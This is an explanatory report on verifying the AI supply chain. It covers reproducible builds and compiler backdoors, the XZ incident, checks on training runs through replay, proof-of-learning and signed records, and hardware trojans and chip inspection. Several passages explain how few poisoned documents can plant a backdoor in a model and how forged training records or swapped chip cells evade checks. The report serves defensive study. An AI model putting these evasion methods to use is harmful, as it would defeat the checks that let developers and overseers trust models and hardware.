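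A reproducible build can also stop being reproducible over time. The same report covers a study of F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, in which researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that had once been reproducible. About 17% no longer built, mostly because something they depended on had disappeared. Of those that did build, 94% were still reproducible. A company that wants to recheck its software in five years should therefore keep copies of everything used to build it.

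### Thompson's compiler

Reproducible builds can also miss a backdoor inserted by the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run. Builders have to use the same environment, so they normally use the same compiler and would all get the same backdoored result.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how a tampered compiler could leave no trace in any source code. He first changed a compiler's source so that it recognised the Unix login program and added a secret password while compiling it. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted that, so he made a second change, which caused the compiler to recognise its own source and insert both changes whenever it compiled a new copy of itself.

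An attacker compiles this version once, installs it and deletes both changes from the source. The installed compiler still contains them. When someone uses it to compile the clean compiler source, it adds the changes to the new compiler, which does the same to the next one. Reading the source of the login program and the compiler would not reveal the attack.

Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", especially code from companies that employ people like him. Owning everything does not remove the need for trust, because a company that writes its own compiler still has to trust the engineers who write it.

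### Wheeler's reply: compile it twice

In 2005, David A. Wheeler published a way to detect this attack, which he called diverse double-compiling, and in his 2009 doctoral thesis he formally proved that it works. The method needs a second compiler that does not contain the same backdoor.

In a toy example, A is the suspect compiler and T is the second one. On an imaginary processor, the codes 3 and 7 both mean "add". T always writes 3, and A's source contains instructions to write 7. Suppose A's own program is a single addition, and an attacker's hidden code would appear as an extra 9.

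| Step | Result if A is clean | Result if A has a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the installed copy of A | 7 | 7 9 |
| Compile A's source with A | 7 | 7 9 |
| Compile A's source with T | 3 | 3 |
| Compile A's source again, using the program T just produced | 7 | 7 |

Compiling the source code of a compiler, A, with A itself can't show whether A has been tampered with, because a corrupt A would reproduce itself exactly. Compiling that source with a second compiler, T, produces a program whose machine code differs from A's, because T translates the same source differently. But this program follows the instructions in A's source, so when it compiles that source again, the result should be identical to a clean A. If the installed copy of A contains extra code, it will differ from this result.

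Wheeler tried this method on real compilers. He used Intel's compiler to check a version of GCC, the most widely used free compiler, and got an exact match. The method also detected a Lisp compiler that another researcher had deliberately corrupted.

The method works only if T can compile A's source correctly and that source is the right version. A must give the same output every time it compiles the same input, or a clean compiler will fail the test. The machine and the program that compares the files must not hide any difference between the files. T may have flaws or even a backdoor, as long as they don't affect how it compiles A. An attacker could still evade the test by corrupting both compilers in matching ways, but this is harder if different people wrote them, and harder still if the tester repeats the check with a third compiler.

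A match shows only that the installed compiler corresponds to its source. If the attacker put the backdoor in the source, as Jia Tan did with XZ, both builds will contain it, so someone still has to read the code.

### Starting from 357 bytes

Wheeler's method needs a second, existing compiler. Another approach, called bootstrappable builds, doesn't rely on any existing compiler. Developers of the Linux distribution Guix start from a program of just 357 bytes, according to Malka, which is small enough for an expert to check byte by byte. That program is used to build a very simple assembler, which builds a better one, and so on up to a modern C compiler. Every later tool comes from source that people can read, so an old compiler cannot pass on a hidden backdoor. The resulting compiler could also serve as T in Wheeler's test.

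This still requires trusting the processor, the operating system that runs the first steps, and all the source code along the way. XZ Utils shows why the source matters. NixOS needs the program early in its bootstrap to unpack the source of other basic tools, before it has the tools to build XZ Utils from the repository. It therefore used the maintainer's archive, and the malicious version got into the bootstrap. The backdoor was not designed to work on NixOS, but a different one in the same place could in principle have altered other programs' source while unpacking it, before it was compiled.

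### Would it have helped to own XZ Utils?

A company that owned XZ Utils could have employed Collin and given him a colleague. That would probably have stopped this attack, which worked because he was an exhausted volunteer with nobody to help him. NYKevin (2025), in *Long battle*, a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, points out that an employer can order its staff to have all code reviewed and to build it on a standard system, the only one that holds the signing key. If releases had to come from the repository, Jia Tan's altered script would have stayed out of the archive unless a reviewer had approved it.

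An employer also knows who its staff are and can sue them. Lins and colleagues consider this weak protection, because a careful attacker will make sabotage look like an honest mistake. The XZ attacker, who spent more than two years contributing to the project, might also have been willing to apply for a job at a target company.

In the same discussion, linuxrocks123 replies that companies do not apply such rules to open-source code from outside, since no employee will review every line of something the size of a web browser. For most companies, XZ Utils was outside open-source code, so strict rules for in-house work would not have covered it.

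If XZ Utils had been closed software, outsiders could not have read its code. Kekalainen argues that people can trust only open-source software, because outsiders cannot audit the rest. The case supports him less than it might seem to, since nobody reading the public code caught the backdoor in the five weeks it was there. Freund noticed a slow login and did much of his analysis on the running program, which he could have done with closed software. FireEye found the planted code in Orion without its source. But the public source let Freund show how the backdoor got into the program and that the archive differed from the repository. It also let other people check his work at once, and distributors were removing the library within a day.

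A company can pay for maintainers and reviewers and still leave the code public. Hiring one full-time person for each of the 11,508 packages in Cesarano and Monperrus's reference set, at $200,000 a year each, would cost about $2.3 billion a year. The largest AI developers could afford that together, and the cost could be lower because many packages are small enough to share a maintainer.

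## Checking a training run by repeating or recording it

If a training run is reproducible, as software builds can be, an outsider can repeat it and compare the hash of the resulting weights with the published one. Several groups have now trained models in a way that others can repeat bit for bit, and the overhead seems to be falling. Cesarano and Monperrus think this check is impossible because training is "inherently non-reproducible", but that is true only of training as most people do it.

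### Why two identical runs usually differ

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round the rest away. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits. Writing 100,000,001 exactly takes 27, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 in this format gives 100,000,000 again. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, but subtracting first and adding the 1 afterwards gives 1.

Training repeats one step, in which the machines process a batch of data, calculate a change to every weight, and apply it. Each step involves very long sums. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, split each sum into parts and work on them at the same time. Some programs add each part to the total as soon as it is ready, so the order of addition depends on small differences in timing. Others choose the fastest of several methods, which add in different orders. The order also changes when a run uses a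 different number of GPUs.

Changing the type of chip causes more differences, and *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes several. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat the very smallest numbers as zero, and Nvidia's normally don't. Random numbers also differ, because each platform's generator produces a different sequence from the same starting value.

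These differences begin in the last digit and then grow. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights on AMD and Nvidia chips, using the chip makers' standard software for the main calculations. Both runs had the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. Their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training data, differed from the first step. Over 200 steps the median gap was about 1%, and the largest was 20%. An auditor who repeated a run this way and got a different hash could not tell whether the original run was honest, because an honest run would also produce a mismatch.

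### Making training repeatable

The easiest case is repeating a run on the same machines with the same settings. Cesarano and Monperrus say that even this gives different weights, but Rhyner and colleagues got identical results when they repeated ordinary runs on one or two GPUs, as long as the number of GPUs stayed the same.

Large companies already make training runs repeatable at scale because it helps them find bugs. If two runs should be identical and aren't, something is broken. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues), a project by the University of Michigan and ByteDance, compares runs bit by bit to debug production training. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it made its software deterministic throughout training with "minimal performance overhead". *DASH* (2026), however, finds that deterministic mode can lower throughput by up to 37.9%, and offers a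 faster way to schedule the calculation responsible. Rhyner and colleagues cite a figure of 2% for Megatron Core, Nvidia's training software.

An outside auditor is unlikely to have the same machines, so exact repetition on different hardware is more useful. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) achieved this across three types of Nvidia GPU for models with 23 million and 117 million weights. They calculated at higher precision than needed, rounded the results, and gave the auditor a record of how the original run had rounded values close to a rounding boundary.

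Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn made a complete training run reproducible for a larger model, Open-1B. The model has 1.61 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens (word fragments) for about 28 days, using 48 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Gensyn's software library, RepOps, makes every type of chip add in the same order and round in the same way. Where chips differ in capability, it makes them all behave like the least capable one.

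This made training about five times slower than with PyTorch, the standard software, not counting the time spent hashing the model after every step. With hashing included, the slowdown was about 6.7 times, based on Gensyn's figures. To limit the slowdown, Gensyn used 8-bit arithmetic for most of the work, and the model predicted text slightly worse than a 16-bit version. It was also trained on only a tenth as much data as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and scored lower on average in tests.

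Rhyner and colleagues found a method that needs less computation and makes the order of addition irrelevant instead of fixing it. They train with 4-bit numbers, which are short enough that a 32-bit running total can usually hold every intermediate sum without rounding. If nothing is rounded, every order gives the same answer. This was true of 99.2% of the results they measured on web text. Their software, CertiSum, proves this with a quick check where it can and uses slower, exact arithmetic for the rest.

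With CertiSum, the 8-billion-weight model was bit-for-bit identical on AMD and Nvidia chips after 200 steps. Switching between one, two and four GPUs mid-run did not change the result either. On AMD chips, training with large batches of data took 12% to 61% longer than ordinary 4-bit training, and training with smaller batches took up to 77% longer. However, 200 steps on at most four GPUs is a much smaller test than a full run on thousands.

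This kind of repetition could expose tampered chips, much as Wheeler's second compiler exposes a tampered compiler. If one company's chips or drivers secretly altered a training run, repeating it on another company's hardware should give a different hash. AMD and Nvidia hardware is not fully independent, though, because TSMC manufactures chips for both companies.

So "inherently" is too strong. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproducibility for large models a "tractable engineering problem", which seems closer to the truth, although most of the paper's evidence concerns running finished models. But the developer has to prepare for it before training starts, because nobody can exactly repeat a run that used ordinary software and left the order of addition to chance.

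### Replaying part of a run

Repeating a whole run takes at least as much computation as the original. At the speeds Gensyn reports, a single H100 would need about 2.4 years to repeat Open-1B's training but about 15 minutes to repeat a typical step, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check a few steps each. It published the training data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Its audit program can replay any step on one computer by doing the work of all 48 GPUs in turn and adding the results in the original order. If every step's hash matches, the volunteers have together checked the whole run. But every check depends on RepOps, Gensyn's proprietary library, so a cautious auditor would want someone else to write a second version.

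Checking a random sample of the segments between checkpoints saves effort and works well against a developer who faked much of the run. If a tenth of the segments are false, ten random checks have a 65% chance of hitting at least one. But an attacker who wants to add a backdoor may need to alter only one segment. Open-1B has about 810 segments, so ten random checks would find the altered one only 1.2% of the time, and a 90% chance of finding it would require checking 729.

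Repeatable training also makes records much smaller. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a full audit trail might save the weights and other details at every step, but warn that storage would become a bottleneck. For Open-1B, the weights and the running averages kept alongside them take up about 16 gigabytes. Saving them at all 80,957 steps would take about 1.3 petabytes, compared with about 13 terabytes for saving them every 100 steps and letting an auditor recompute the steps in between.

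### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

Two earlier methods were designed to work without exact repetition. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021 to settle who had trained a model. The developer keeps checkpoints and a list of the data used between them. A verifier reruns some of the segments between checkpoints, preferably those where the weights changed most, and accepts the record if the results are close enough to the saved checkpoints.

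The method assumed that faking such a record would take as much computation as training the model. Rui Zhang and colleagues showed in 2022 that it could take less, and in 2023 Congyu Fang and colleagues found forgeries that took even less and worked under a range of verification settings. Forgery is possible because a verifier has to allow for the rounding differences that occur in honest runs, and a forger can make up steps that fit within that allowance.

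Proof-of-training-data, which Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud introduced in 2023, adds a test based on memorization. A model briefly does unusually well on data it has just seen, so the verifier can check whether each checkpoint does better on the data supposedly used just before it than on data supposedly used later. The developer also has to commit to a random starting value in advance, so it can't try many and keep the most convenient. These tests caught all the forgeries of proof-of-learning known at the time.

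Donaghy and colleagues object that both methods could miss a backdoor, because planting one takes very few examples. This seems right, since leaving a few hundred documents off the list would hardly affect a test of closeness or memory, though it would almost certainly change the hash in an exact replay.

### Verde: finding the first step in dispute

*Verde* (2025) describes a way to settle disputes when two parties train the same model from the same instructions. Each party keeps a hash of its model's complete state after every step. If the final hashes differ, a referee without the resources to train the model can still find out which party is wrong.

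The referee first compares the hashes from halfway through the run. If they match, the referee searches the second half, and if they differ, the referee searches the first. Repeating this narrows a million steps to one in about 20 rounds, since 2^20 is slightly more than a million. The two parties began that remaining step in the same state and ended it in different ones.

Recomputing even one training step can require many gigabytes of data and a powerful machine. The referee therefore finds the first operation within the step on which the parties disagree, such as a matrix multiplication, and recomputes only that operation.

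The scheme needs at least one honest party, and someone has to pay for a second training run. If both parties use the same compromised software package, they may get the same wrong result, and no dispute will arise. Rhyner and colleagues also point out that Verde assumes all chips round in the same way, which is untrue for low-precision formats, and that it doesn't cover sums spread over several GPUs.

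### Signed records of training

A developer can also have a training run recorded and signed as it happens. Nobody then needs to repeat the run to check it, so this works even if a second run would give a different result. However, the person checking the record has to trust whoever signed it.

In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) describe a platform they built that trains models for its users and keeps its own record of the training. Users submit a dataset, a starting model and settings, but they can't run their own code, because it might falsify the record. The platform hashes the inputs, the finished model and the logs, notes the software environment, and signs the record using the in-toto format.

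In tests on one PC with small models, producing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. Larger files would take longer to hash, but a bigger obstacle is that the platform doesn't let users run their own code. It handles only a few standard kinds of job, and a leading developer could hardly work that way because it constantly changes its training code.

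AIBoMGen detects changes made to the files after signing. It does not protect against a dishonest operator, a thief who steals the platform's only signing key, or an intruder who makes the platform sign a false record. An intruder similarly made LiteLLM's pipeline sign a malicious release. AIBoMGen also checks its own software for known flaws with Trivy, the scanner through which attackers had reached LiteLLM in an earlier attack, in March 2026.

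*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) relies on hardware instead. It trains models inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor designed to keep code and data isolated even from the machine's operator. The prototype uses an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100. It hashes the model's design, the settings, the training data and the finished weights, and the Intel processor signs these hashes together with a measurement of the software that computed them. An outsider can then confirm that particular data produced particular weights without seeing either, provided someone they trust supplies the correct hashes for comparison.

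PAL\*M hashes each document in a large dataset as the training program reads it. Large datasets don't fit in the protected memory, so if PAL\*M hashed the dataset only once at the start, the operator could swap a document on the disk afterwards. Programs usually read documents in random order, so PAL\*M multiplies the individual hashes together, which gives the same product in any order. Each hash also includes the document's position in the dataset, so the product will be wrong if the operator supplies a different document from the one requested.

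Training GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, took 0.014% longer when the data fitted in protected memory and 5.61% longer when it stayed on disk. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, took at most 2.27% longer for three models with roughly 4 to 8 billion weights. These figures exclude the slowdown from Intel's isolation itself, because the machine used for comparison already had it switched on.

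All these tests used a single GPU, and Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across many machines to future work. Anyone who relies on the record must trust Intel and Nvidia, and also whoever has physical access to the machine, because the design does not protect against physical attacks. Other researchers have used such attacks to forge this kind of statement.

Records are useful only if someone rejects models that lack them. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that checks each model before a company deploys it or trains it further. The gate looks for signed claims about the training run's data, code, software packages, settings, chips and timing, all tied to the hash of the model file. It then admits the model, blocks it or holds it for human review. Tan and colleagues have published a plan for testing the gate but no results. The gate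 would confirm who signed the claims, but a dishonest developer with a valid key could still describe a run that never took place.

A hardware record and a partial replay would work well together because they fail in different ways. Someone who extracts a signing key from a processor can forge the record, but the key won't help them make a false training step match an auditor's rerun on another machine.

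### Which checks an outsider could run

Nearly all of these checks need the developer's cooperation. An auditor needs the training data, code and checkpoints to replay any part of a run. Gensyn published them for Open-1B, so anyone can check that run. The leading developers keep theirs secret, although they could let an auditor run the replay on their premises. Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data require much the same material, and Verde requires a second trainer who has the data and code.

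PAL\*M requires less of the developer after training. Once the developer has trained a model on suitable hardware and released the signed record, anyone can verify the signature without learning the developer's secrets. Anyone with the platform's public key can also check AIBoMGen's records. If the developer took none of these steps, an outsider can only examine the finished model.

Even with full cooperation, a perfect match shows only that the stated data and code produced the weights. If an attacker planted documents on the web and the developer collected them, repeating the run on the same data will reproduce the backdoor, and a signed record will list the planted documents under a correct hash. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that poisoned but valid data "will evade detection" on their platform. Open-1B's dataset is public, but it contains 332 million documents, and a few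 hundred poisoned ones can be enough to plant a backdoor.

Repeatable training becomes more useful once somebody has found a backdoor. Investigators could test the saved checkpoints to see when the behaviour first appeared. With checkpoints every 100 steps, this might narrow the search from 400 billion tokens to about 470 million, unless the attacker had scattered the poisoned documents throughout the dataset. They could then repeat the run from the last clean checkpoint without the suspect documents and see whether the backdoor still appears.

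## Chip manufacture: trusted factories and microscope inspection

Repeating a training run on another company's hardware may reveal that a chip calculates wrongly, but it doesn't reveal what is inside the chip. A buyer who wants to know that can use a factory with vetted staff and procedures, or take chips apart and compare them with the design. The US Defense Department relied on vetted factories for two decades, but they fell behind the rest of the industry, and it has had to accept other kinds of evidence.

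Engineers use software to design a chip and produce its layout, a file giving the position of every transistor and wire. A factory then makes masks from the layout and uses them to print the pattern onto silicon. A factory that makes chips designed by other companies is called a foundry. Someone with access to the files or the masks could add a hardware trojan, a malicious change to the chip's circuitry that no update can remove.

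### The Trusted Foundry programme

The US government once had its own chip plant, which the National Security Agency (NSA) opened in 1990 and the company National Semiconductor ran, according to *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025). In 2004 the NSA and the Defense Department started the Trusted Foundry programme, which paid IBM for access to its advanced plants. The programme aimed to obtain chips that no adversary had altered, for use in weapons, intelligence and communications.

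The programme vetted people and processes. GAO's *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015), testimony from Congress's audit office, explains that suppliers needed security clearances for their staff and buildings. By August 2014 the department had accredited 64 suppliers, but only IBM offered the leading-edge technology it needed. DoD (2012) had already made accreditation compulsory for suppliers of chips customised for military use.

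In October 2014 IBM announced that it was handing its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, and it completed the transfer in July 2015. GlobalFoundries was based in the United States, but its main investor was Mubadala, an investment arm of the United Arab Emirates' government. The American committee that reviews foreign investments approved the sale, and the Defense Department moved its contract to GlobalFoundries' US arm. GAO criticised the department for depending on a single supplier, a problem the department's own advisers had raised in 2005.

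The new owner was also falling behind. The industry names each generation of chip technology in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* (Merritt, 2017) reports that in 2017 the department's one trusted plant could make nothing newer than 32 nm, when commercial plants had already reached 10 nm. In 2018 GlobalFoundries decided to stop at 12 nm. It still runs accredited plants in New York and Vermont, and in 2023 it won a ten-year contract to supply older types of chip.

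The department could do little to prevent any of this. It buys small numbers of unusual chips, and leading manufacturers "sometimes actively avoid" its business, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The Academies add that neither the department nor its contractors could afford to keep a leading-edge plant just for military chips.

### The turn towards evidence about the chip

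If the department will never control the best factories, it needs a way to trust chips from factories it does not control. Merritt describes a 2017 plan to make any foundry usable for classified designs by 2019. The plan proved optimistic, but the idea of measuring assurance survived. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) defines hardware assurance as an "evidence-supported level of confidence" that a chip has no unexpected features or behaviour, and sets three levels. A chip needs a higher level if its failure or subversion would do more damage to the country.

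DoD's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) still tells military buyers to get custom chips from accredited suppliers when they can. Otherwise they may use evidence-based assurance or another method that a senior official has approved. Evidence-based assurance weighs accreditation alongside other evidence, such as test results and a chip's security features.

In August 2026 the NSA published a catalogue of threats to custom chips, sorted into 18 categories, and the first of three planned reports on how to counter them, according to IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. The first report covers the lowest of three levels, where a failure would reduce the government's capabilities but leave the essential ones working. According to Rambus, which sells chip security technology, the report's main rule is that buyers must use accredited suppliers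 unless they request a waiver, and should carry out extra checks if any stage of the work happens elsewhere.

The report mainly covers packages with a single piece of silicon and leaves out firmware. Today's leading AI chips combine one or more large processors with stacks of memory in one package, so even a developer that followed the guidance closely would have gaps to fill.

The government also still funds trusted factories. In 2024 it gave Intel $3 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme meant to produce advanced chips for the military (Albon, 2024, *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply*). In July 2026 Intel completed a defence-backed prototype programme tied to its 18A manufacturing process (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel Foundry completes US microelectronics prototype program*). The same month, the Pentagon invited bids for up to $500 million of work by American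 foundries (Jamison, 2026, *DMEA Issues Solicitation for Potential $500M Rapid Assured Access Contract Vehicle*).

Blessing has two criticisms of this policy. Officials have often waived the rules to save money or time, which has let many contractors avoid them. The department is also as exposed to Intel's commercial decisions as it once was to IBM's. Contracts with more than one foundry would reduce that exposure, which may be why the July invitation provides for several awards.

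### Two demonstrations of hardware trojans

Nobody has publicly documented a trojan that a factory secretly put into a commercial chip. The evidence that this is possible comes from researchers who built or simulated trojans themselves.

In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed that an attacker could sabotage a chip without changing its visible layout. Their method altered the doping, which is the small amounts of other elements that manufacturers add to silicon to control how each transistor conducts. They changed the doping of a few transistors in the design of a random number generator, a circuit that produces secret keys. The generator's output still looked random and passed the standard tests, but an attacker who knew about the change could guess the keys. The wires and the shapes of the transistors stayed the same, so an ordinary microscope image would not reveal the change. A year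 later, other researchers found that some electron microscope techniques can reveal doping, but Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues expect these techniques to be expensive and difficult to use across a whole chip (*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, 2026).

In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan presented A2, a tiny analogue circuit added to a processor. It stored a little electric charge each time a particular unusual event happened nearby. If the event happened often enough in quick succession, the charge built up and the circuit gave the attacker's program full control of the processor. Otherwise the charge leaked away. The researchers had a chip made with A2 in it. The attack worked, and none of the ordinary programs they ran set it off.

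Testing finished chips is a weak defence against a trojan like A2, because the tester has to find the trigger by chance. If a trojan were triggered by one particular 64-bit number, a machine trying a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all. Inspecting the circuitry avoids this problem because the trojan is present even when it hasn't been triggered.

### Looking for 40 changes among 3.4 million cells

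*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested how well inspection works, using four chips that Moos had designed during his doctorate, from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm generations. Each chip contained hundreds of thousands of standard cells, small ready-made blocks that carry out simple logical operations.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the researchers couldn't add trojans to finished chips, so Moos altered the design files instead. He made ten changes per chip at random positions. Four replaced a working cell in the file with filler, so the chip looked as if a factory had added a cell. The other six replaced a cell in the file with a different one, so the chip looked as if a factory had swapped one. His colleagues then had to find the differences without knowing where they were.

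Researchers ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip to expose the cells, took thousands of pictures with a scanning electron microscope, and joined the pictures together. Software then compared each cell with the design file.

| Generation | Cells | Area examined | Changes found | False alarms | Microscope time | Analysis time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours | 2 hours |
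| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours | 3 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours | 5 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours | 4 hours |

Puschner and colleagues found 37 of the 40 changes, with 517 false alarms. The three they missed were all swapped cells on the newest chip. Dust and debris caused some of the false alarms, and on the 28 nm chip a single hair could hide a whole row of cells. They give the effort in hours. If we assume microscope time costs $100 an hour, the imaging would cost $2,300 to $5,300 per chip, plus preparation and staff, and the process destroys the chip.

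This result is encouraging for older chips, because a person can check a few hundred false alarms and a factory that made such changes would have run a serious risk of getting caught. But Moos placed his changes at random, whereas a real attacker would choose ones that are hard to see.

### Cells that look the same and do opposite things

Puschner's team thought a better microscope and a cleaner room might reveal the changes they had missed. Dorschel and colleagues re-examined the same images to see whether picture quality was the problem. They averaged up to 50 pictures of each type of cell to remove noise, then compared the positions of the vias, tiny vertical connections that show up as bright dots.

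With this method they found all 24 swapped cells, including the three that the original team had missed. False alarms for swapped cells fell from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip and from 136 to 30 on the 90 nm chip, but rose from 11 to 16 on the 40 nm chip. On the 65 nm chip they jumped from 6 to more than 5,000 because the software mistook bright flaws in the images for vias.

They also found cells that no one could tell apart using this kind of picture, however much it improved. Five pairs of cells on the 28 nm chip had identical patterns of vias but did different things, and the 40 and 90 nm chips had one such pair each. In nearly all the closest matches, one cell outputs a 1 whenever the other outputs a 0.

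Dorschel and colleagues tested how much damage a swap could do by replacing two cells in the 28 nm version of a small processor's design with their look-alikes. In simulation, the altered processor gave every program the highest level of access. They didn't manufacture it, and they acknowledge that someone would notice the problem once an ordinary program did something it should not be able to do. A trojan that stayed hidden until triggered would need many more changes.

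The designer can prevent this by avoiding the nine types of cell that make up the five identical pairs, so that a factory has no cells it can swap unnoticed. Doing so increased this processor's area by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. Only the company that designs the chip can make this change, so owning the design brings a clear security benefit here.

Dorschel and colleagues expect newer chip generations to have more look-alike cells, because cells become more regular as they shrink. This seems plausible, but they examined only one chip at 28 nm and none newer. They also considered only attackers who swap one standard cell for another. They believe no practical defence exists against a factory willing to change anything, including the doping.

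### The problem of size

Leading AI chips are newer and far larger than the chips in these experiments. Nvidia's 2022 H100 has an area of 814 mm² and is made with a process from TSMC's 5 nm family. At the speed Puschner's team managed on their 28 nm chip, photographing an H100 would take one microscope about three and a half years. At the same error rate, the inspection would produce about 300,000 false alarms.

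The real task would be harder, since smaller features need more detailed pictures, which take longer to make. A table in the University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) lists imaging times for a chip 1.5 mm square that range from a few minutes to nearly 31 days, depending on the settings. Some of the newest processes, including Intel's 18A, also put power wiring on the back of the chip. Unless it was removed first, this wiring would probably block the view that both German studies relied on.

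A well-funded laboratory could do much better than a university by using microscopes built for photographing chips, running many of them at once, and concentrating on the parts that matter most for security, such as the circuits that store keys. But concentrating on those parts would leave most of the chip unexamined.

X-rays can show the inside of a chip without grinding it away. In 2024 a team at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland reached a resolution of 4 nm on a sample from a commercial chip, but the sample was a tiny fragment, and the imaging needed a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that fills a large building. Infrared light also passes through silicon and needs much simpler equipment, but the pictures are too coarse to identify individual cells. For now, nobody can examine every chip in detail and then use it.

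### How many chips to inspect

Since detailed inspection destroys chips, a buyer can only check a sample. Suppose 1% of the chips in a large delivery have been altered, the buyer picks chips at random, and inspection always detects an altered one. Each chip has a 99% chance of being clean, so the chance that n chips are all clean is 0.99^n. For a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, 0.99^n must be no more than 0.05, so the buyer must inspect at least 299 chips.

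When a small fraction of the chips has been altered, the buyer can estimate how many to inspect by dividing 3 by that fraction. If one chip in a thousand is altered, the buyer needs to inspect about 3,000. If inspection spots only half of the altered chips, the buyer needs to inspect twice as many.

Destroying 299 AI chips would cost about $9 million, assuming a price of $30,000 each. A company buying hundreds of thousands of them could afford that, but fully photographing each one at the speed above would take about 1,000 years of microscope time.

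Inspectors can detect some attacks with a much smaller sample. If someone alters the layout file or the masks, every chip made from those masks will have the trojan, so a thorough inspection of one chip could find it. To avoid this, an attacker has to tamper with fewer chips, perhaps by swapping some during delivery.

Sampling gives almost no protection against an attacker who targets a single chip. If one of 100,000 chips is altered, inspecting 299 of them gives a 0.3% chance of finding it. The buyer would need to check every chip with a method that leaves it working, and such methods show less detail. Apple, for example, photographs the components of the servers for its Private Cloud Compute service before sealing them. Such photographs could reveal an extra or substituted part, but not a few altered transistors.

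### Why designing a chip is different from making it

Most AI developers that design chips own neither the factory nor the design software. For its Jalapeño chip, OpenAI relied on Broadcom for silicon implementation, which normally means turning a design into a layout, and on TSMC for manufacture. Chip designers also buy ready-made blocks of circuitry from other companies, and most use software from a handful of vendors. According to Rambus, the NSA's list of points where an attacker could interfere includes design software, these ready-made blocks, manufacturing, testing, packaging and delivery.

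A developer that designs its own chip has the layout file, which Puschner's method needs for comparison with the finished chip. Companies like Nvidia keep their layout files secret. A buyer without the file can compare chips with one another, but this can't reveal a trojan that all of them share. A suspicious customer, as China's government might be with Nvidia's chips, therefore depends heavily on the seller's assurances.

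A match between the chip and the layout shows only that the factory followed the layout. Both German teams assumed the design was clean, so a trojan inserted by a dishonest engineer or a tampered design tool would pass their inspection, just as the XZ backdoor would have passed a reproducible build. Design tools pose the same problem as Thompson's compiler, because they turn a description people can read into one they can't. Checking the result with a different vendor's software is a partial answer, somewhat like Wheeler's use of a second compiler.

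An AI company could go further and try to build its own factory. Money may be less of an obstacle than it was for the Defense Department, since a leading-edge plant costs tens of billions of dollars and Anthropic alone has signed about $321 billion in leases. Acquiring the skills that TSMC took decades to develop would be harder. GlobalFoundries gave up trying to keep pace even though making chips was its whole business. A company that succeeded would still have to buy its most advanced printing machines from ASML in the Netherlands, the only supplier. The risk of tampering would also move from the foundry's employees to the company's own, and outsiders would be no better able to check the chips.

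### OpenTitan and open designs

Publishing a chip's design lets outsiders look for trojans in it. OpenTitan, a project that Google and several partners launched in 2019, has published the design of a small security chip. The chip acts as a root of trust, which checks a machine's firmware before letting the machine start. Google announced in February 2025 that the Taiwanese company Nuvoton had begun producing the chip.

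Anyone can read OpenTitan's logic and test it in simulation, which no customer can do with an Nvidia chip. But a factory still has to turn the design into silicon with its own cells and masks, some of which are trade secrets. Users have no equivalent of a hash to check that their chip matches the published design. Dorschel and colleagues hid their trojan in Ibex, the open processor design that OpenTitan uses, and its openness would not have stopped a factory from swapping the cells.

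Small chips are much easier to inspect, though. At Puschner's speed, a 4 mm² security chip would take about six days to photograph, compared with years for an AI processor. It therefore makes sense to put the most sensitive functions, such as approving firmware, on a small separate chip with a public design, and to inspect a few chips from each batch, which destroys them. This would protect the startup process, but the main processor could still contain a trojan.

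### What the highest security level asks for

In 2024 RAND published five security levels for protecting a model's weights from theft. The highest, SL5, is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged that no developer could reach SL5 yet, and that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. It counts equipment from suppliers among the routes an attacker could use. The SL5 Task Force, a later effort to turn SL5 into a detailed standard, treats the supply chain as a separate subject, alongside networks, machines, buildings and staff.

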